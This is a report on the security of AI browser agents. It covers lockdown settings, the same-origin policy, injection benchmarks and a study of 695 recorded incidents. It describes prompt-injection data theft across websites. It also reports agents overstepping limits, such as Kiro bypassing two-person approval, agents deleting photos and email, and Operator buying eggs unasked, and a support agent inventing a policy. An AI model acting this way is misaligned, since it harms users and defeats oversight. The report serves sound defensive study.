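| Chrome's origin sets | The agent can sort, because Chrome lets it act on the email site | Send or delete mail, unless the critic objects |
| Lockdown Mode | The user has to upload messages and apply the labels by hand | Give bad advice about the messages |

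The restrictions that stop the agent from sending mail also stop it from doing the task. A drawback of link approval is that links for unsubscribing or tracking a parcel are often unique to the recipient, so a public crawler is unlikely to have seen them.

A connected app offers a better compromise than a browser. In business workspaces, administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, are available to people in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises administrators against allowing actions whose effects an attacker might see, and treats actions visible only to trusted people as a medium risk. An administrator could therefore allow labelling and drafting but not sending, if the email app offers them as separate actions. The user would review and send the drafts. The agent would still do most of the work, but it could remove labels in bulk by mistake, as Operator did in testing.

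Letting an agent label email but not send it is harder when the agent works through the screen. A rule about websites applies to the whole email site, so it can't allow one button and forbid another. Software would have to inspect each action, as the card designed by Irshad and colleagues does. This is a good reason to follow OpenAI's advice to cloud browser users and prefer a connected app when one can do the job.

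### The pressure to loosen limits

The argument for strict limits is strongest when the task doesn't need the access they remove. The first version of the cloud browser could not sign in or pay, but OpenAI suggested using it to find flights, check restaurant availability and look for an item in a nearby shop. The restriction hardly affected these tasks, and it meant that no prompt injection could make the browser act in the user's accounts on other websites. Engineers can also check in advance what a fixed rule permits.

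But companies have repeatedly relaxed their limits. OpenAI let the cloud browser sign in to websites within two months of launch. The current version's suggested tasks include comparing plans in a utility account and updating records in accounting software. Anthropic replaced its block on financial sites with a request for permission. These changes suggest the companies expect people to want an agent that can use their accounts. The MacStories reviewer wanted one to check analytics on signed-in websites, which was the tedious part of the job.

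Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) describe the same trade-off between security and usefulness across seven products in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. The most restrictive designs give the agent only limited information about a page, which makes it much less useful. The least restrictive designs let the agent use the browser almost as a person does, which they say undermines decades of work on browser security.

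Users can also loosen the limits themselves. By default, the cloud browser asks before it opens a new website, but users can choose "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against. Anyone with Lockdown Mode on a personal account can turn it off for a single chat from the message box. Willison quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk because he thinks the protection is worth the lost features for them. OpenAI labels some other risky features "Elevated Risk" but lets users decide whether to use them.

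None of this shows how many people switch protections off, and a user who unlocks one chat still has protection in the others. But people have most reason to unlock a chat when they need live websites or connected accounts, so the unprotected chats are likely to be the ones where an injection could do the most damage. Users should be less likely to switch off limits that fit the task than a single strict setting. For example, a user comparing flights loses nothing if the software withholds the agent's access to their email.

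## Outside tests and recorded failures of deployed agents

Someone using a browsing agent depends on all of its safeguards at once, under whatever settings they have chosen. Developers mostly publish results for one safeguard at a time, such as how often the model asks for confirmation or how many injections it resists, and these results don't show how the safeguards and settings work together. For example, a model that resists most injections is riskier in a browser that lets it read every page than in one that restricts which pages it can read. Outside researchers can test the product as people use it, and they have less reason to pick a flattering test, although some have products to sell.

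A demonstration shows that an agent can fail in a particular way, usually after someone has worked hard to cause the failure. A measured rate shows how often the failure occurs in one set of tests. A record of harm shows that the failure happened to somebody outside a test. Neither a single demonstration nor a long list of incidents shows how likely a failure is.

### The rule that keeps websites apart

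The separation between websites that Google wants to preserve in Chrome comes from the same-origin policy, which browsers have followed since 1995, according to the University of Washington. The policy also applies when one page is embedded in another, as many advertisements are. It blocks only automatic transfers, so people can still copy and paste between sites.

A browser treats an automated agent much like the user, so the policy that keeps sites separate may not stop the agent from carrying information between them. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested the extent of this problem in seven agentic browsers.

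The researchers built harmless test pages about a fictional person called Alice. One page said that she liked cats, and a page embedded in it from a different website said that she liked horses. If an agent mentioned horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it could read across the boundary between the two websites. The researchers recorded an ability as present if an agent showed it once, and as absent only after at least three failed tries.

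| Product | Read an embedded page from another site | Typed on pages when asked | Barriers in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Used accounts only in its logged-in setting |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | Refused instructions on a page; read other tabs only with permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Refused instructions on a page; read other tabs only with permission |
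| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | Refused instructions on a page; did not read other sites' tabs |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only with permission | Asked to switch to agent mode first |
| Brave Leo | No | No | Read other tabs only with permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | None on reading other tabs |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | Received only the text that the user chose to send |

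The agents in the first four rows could both read across the boundary and act on pages, which is what an attacker would need. The researchers completed a data theft only against Atlas in agent mode, using their own pages and a simplified injection. An embedded page could take information from the page around it, and the surrounding page could take information from the embedded one. For Gemini, Claude and Comet, the researchers showed that both abilities were present but found no injection that worked. Gemini's result fits Google's account of Chrome's first version, which did not yet restrict what the agent could read.

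Confirmation helped in one case. The researchers had set the Claude extension to "Act without asking", but it still asked for confirmation before following instructions from an embedded page, and changed the surrounding page only after they said yes. They don't think users should rely on these prompts, because earlier research found that people often miss warnings or click through them.

Atlas in agent mode and the Claude extension could also read a password that appeared on the screen only as dots. If someone takes over to type a password and hands back control before submitting the form, the agent may therefore be able to read it, even if the product took no screenshots during the takeover.

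Atlas, Gemini and Comet sometimes mixed information from different websites in their saved chat history, which creates risks even without an injection. For example, a fake bank page could supply a false phone number that the agent later repeats as the real one. No confirmation would catch this, because the agent is only answering a question.

Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end injection attack. That objection is partly fair, since a simplified injection is a poor test of Atlas's resistance. But it doesn't address the researchers' main argument that separation between websites used to depend on a fixed rule and now depends on a model's ability to resist deception. Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out and later declined the report, according to the university. Anthropic and Firefox did not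 respond.

The paper recommends that people avoid these browsers for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give users slightly milder advice, urging caution, especially with the Claude extension, because it can run its own code inside web pages. Microsoft partly funded the work, and its browser was among the safer ones, but the test pages are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests. The products have changed since then, and OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas.

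*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes working data thefts but doesn't name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure. In June, Mascellino's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026) reported that LayerX had got all six AI browsers and extensions it tested, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension, to send a user's login credentials to an attacker. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller companies did not reply. LayerX sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about AI browsers.

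### How often complete products fail

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often data crosses between websites. In their benchmark, SOPBench, an agent first does a task on a page that contains private information, such as a bank account. It then does an ordinary task on a second page, such as a forum, where an attacker has planted an injection. The agent fails only if it writes into the second page exactly the private data that the attacker wanted.

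Researchers tested Atlas and Comet by hand on imitation websites, with three runs for each of the 50 combinations of ten kinds of private page and five kinds of destination. The published results add up to Atlas leaking the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%) and Comet in 61 to 67%, depending on which of three models it used.

| Destination, imitating | Leaks by Atlas, of 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Google Forms | 29 |
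| Reddit | 20 |
| X | 19 |
| Discord | 19 |
| GitHub | 12 |

An attacker can write an entire Google Form but only a post or comment on the other sites, which probably explains much of the difference. This suggests an agent is safer on a page where strangers control only a small part of the text.

All of these sessions contained an attack. The researchers saw no leaks when they removed the injections and the agents visited one site after the other. The rates also depend on how a tester answers requests for confirmation, which an attentive user might refuse. Still, 66% is a bad result for a browser that OpenAI had spent months hardening against injections.

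Data leaked without an attacker in one setting. When the private page was embedded in the second page and the user asked for something that covered everything on the screen, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the private data across every time.

The researchers then built a safeguard for BrowserOS. It labels each piece of data with the site it came from, keeps the label when the agent rewrites the data, and asks the user before any data goes to a different site. This reduced the leak rate on their benchmark to zero, meaning that no data crossed between sites without approval, and slowed the browser by about 2 to 6%. A user who approves every request would still let the data through.

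### A benchmark that separates safety from incompetence

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents WebTrap Farm, a benchmark designed to avoid counting an agent's inability to do a task as a successful defence. For example, an agent that can't find the download button will never download a malicious file. The benchmark has 505 attack tasks: 160 in which the user asks for something harmful, 158 with injections and 187 with deceptive page designs. Each has a harmless twin that requires the same clicks or typing.

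If the agent resists the attack but completes the twin, the researchers count a successful defence. If it fails at both, they leave the task out:

attack success rate = successful attacks / (all attack tasks − tasks the agent was unable to do)

Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed, and the agent cannot do 40 of the tasks. The usual rate is 20%, but the corrected rate is 20 / 60, or 33%.

Wu and colleagues ran the agents with their recommended settings and left the built-in safety mechanisms alone.

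| System | Injections | Deceptive designs | Harmful users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use (Haiku 4.5) | 16.67% | 22.12% | 9.59% | 16.85% |
| Gemini Computer Use (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 14.29% | 25.51% | 1.45% | 15.14% |
| Six open-source agents | 33.54% | 35.27% | 27.34% | 32.55% |

Both commercial systems did about twice as well as the open-source agents, but they still failed roughly one time in six. That is much worse than the near-zero rates Anthropic reports for its own browser product, probably partly because Haiku 4.5 is an older and smaller model. The benchmark also tests the versions that developers build into their own software, so it leaves out protections that Anthropic and Google add for consumers.

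The open-source agents show how much resistance to attacks depends on the software around the model, which determines what the model sees of a page and how it plans and acts. With the same model, GPT-4o, Agent-E resisted 84% of attacks and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 43%. Skyvern was better at completing tasks, which also made it better at completing harmful ones.

The researchers also included pages with no injection or deceptive message, where the agent could still do something unsafe, such as entering card details in a form for choosing a course. One version of Browser Use failed on 41% of such pages with deceptive layouts, compared with 36% when the page also contained an explicit attack. The researchers suggest that obvious attack text sometimes makes the model more cautious. A monitor that looks only for planted instructions would miss the failures on pages without them.

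Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, reports a far lower attack success rate than other papers. None of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which puts the true rate for attacks of that kind below about 2.6%. He argues that the high rates elsewhere come mostly from retired models and automatically optimised attack text.

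That can't be the whole explanation, because Comet leaked data in more than 60% of SOPBench runs while using the same two models, and those attacks were also written by hand. The attacks and the software around the model both differed. Each rate therefore describes one combination of model, product and attack, so even a very good result may not carry over to another browser. Saban found that the models' resistance did not extend to coding, where some handwritten attacks succeeded every time.

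### What 695 recorded incidents show

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied failures that had affected people outside tests. They started with 3,754 records in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched these for product names, tags and words in titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. After reading the linked news reports, they excluded 255 cases that involved no real agent, no actual harm or no failure between an agent and a person, which left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

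The researchers checked a random sample of 280 records that the searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the searches missed roughly 230 incidents, though none of the 23 required a new category.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, in three stages. They also separated low-autonomy cases, where a person was involved in each of the agent's actions, from high-autonomy cases, where the agent took the lead. One incident can appear in several rows.

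| Stage | Failure | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| | People can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| | People can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | People can't easily pause or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| | The agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 91 |
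| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 |
| | People see the error but have no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 |
| | Nobody can repair the harm | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| | Old permissions spread to new uses | 44 | 28 |
| | People become dependent on the agent | 54 | 5 |

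Wang, Zhu and colleagues don't report what share of the incidents involved browser agents, and the collection also covers companion chatbots, voice assistants, coding tools and a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. In the clearest browser case they describe, a journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking him. Operator was supposed to confirm every purchase, so this is the kind of miss implied by its 92% confirmation recall. The researchers point out that an agent that could only report prices would have returned a list.

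Their main conclusion is that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up the agent, and not only on the model. The cases make this concrete:

- **Know:** Customers of the coding tool Cursor believed a support agent called "Sam" when it explained a company policy that did not exist.
- **See:** A user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared.
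- **Stop:** An alignment director at Meta watched an agent delete her email and could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer, it had deleted more than 200 messages.
- **Undo:** An agent that was exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

As the gym case shows, an agent can harm someone who has never used it and who would therefore not receive a confirmation request.

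Approval steps also failed in several ways. In one case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve a change, and took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The researchers want more controls between approving every step and leaving the agent alone, and they note that an agent might not follow a ban typed into its prompt.

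All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy. The researchers take this as a sign that keeping a person closely involved changes the form of a failure without preventing it. The evidence for this is limited because they derived the categories from a collection in which 65% of cases were low-autonomy, and they acknowledge that a different mix might have produced different categories. They also compared separate incidents, not the same agent under different settings. The results for GPT-4o in WebTrap Farm are better evidence that the setup matters, because the model stayed the same.

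### Why a list of incidents has no failure rate

To calculate a failure rate, one needs the number of failures and the number of sessions:

failure rate = sessions that failed / all sessions

Incident collections record only some failures and not the number of tasks attempted, so they can't show how often an agent fails. One unwanted egg purchase by Operator would be a failure rate of 0.1% if people had given it a thousand similar shopping tasks, but 0.0001% if they had given it a million.

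News coverage also skews the list. Journalists are more likely to write about a deleted database than a wrong delivery date, and a journalist whose own agent buys eggs by mistake can report it himself. Many failures never become public because a company handles them privately or nobody notices them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about how common each failure is. Of the 60 cases with no time to intervene, 54 were high-autonomy, but this may partly reflect which systems reporters were covering.

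A database entry doesn't always mean that anyone was harmed, either. *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers the LayerX and University of Washington demonstrations and describes the harm as "potential". Wang, Zhu and colleagues excluded such cases, so their list is a better record of real harm.

### Attempted attacks and confirmed victims

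People who want to influence AI agents are already putting injections on live websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes Comet. They started with about 1.1 million distinct pages, most of which the agent's own filter had flagged, and had three AI models vote on whether each page contained an injection. The models found real injections on 58,036 pages, or 5.3%. Because most of the pages had already been flagged, this figure is not an estimate of the share of the web that contains injections.

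After further checks, the researchers built 32,187 test pages around these injections and added others from an earlier benchmark. In a sample of 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded 0.49 to 4.00% of the time against seven models. When an automated attacker could revise each injection over up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to make the agent change something, rather than just give a false answer, succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

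These tests used models in a simulated environment, without a finished product's safeguards. They suggest that most prompt injections now on the web are crude, and that current models would do much worse against a persistent attacker.

Models also followed injections that they could recognise. In about three-quarters of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, the same model identified it as an attack when Chen and colleagues asked it only to look for one. That is a good argument for a separate monitor, but false alarms remain a problem. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14 to 15% of harmless pages, although these were identical to the attacked pages apart from the injection and so harder to judge than ordinary ones.

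Chen and colleagues report attempted injections but no victims. Some of the attempts may not be criminal, since they include efforts to change an agent's preferences as well as to obtain private data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe deliberate thefts from other kinds of agents. An attacker got into the control panel of a cryptocurrency trading agent and had it transfer about $106,200, and someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. Neither case involved a web page deceiving a consumer's browser agent.

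None of these studies documents a confirmed criminal attack on a user through a browser agent, but that is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. If the lowest success rate in the *BrowseSafe++* tests held for all 32,187 injections from live websites, about 160 would work against an agent with no other protection. Victims might not notice, and the theft would look to the bank or email provider like something the user did from their own account.
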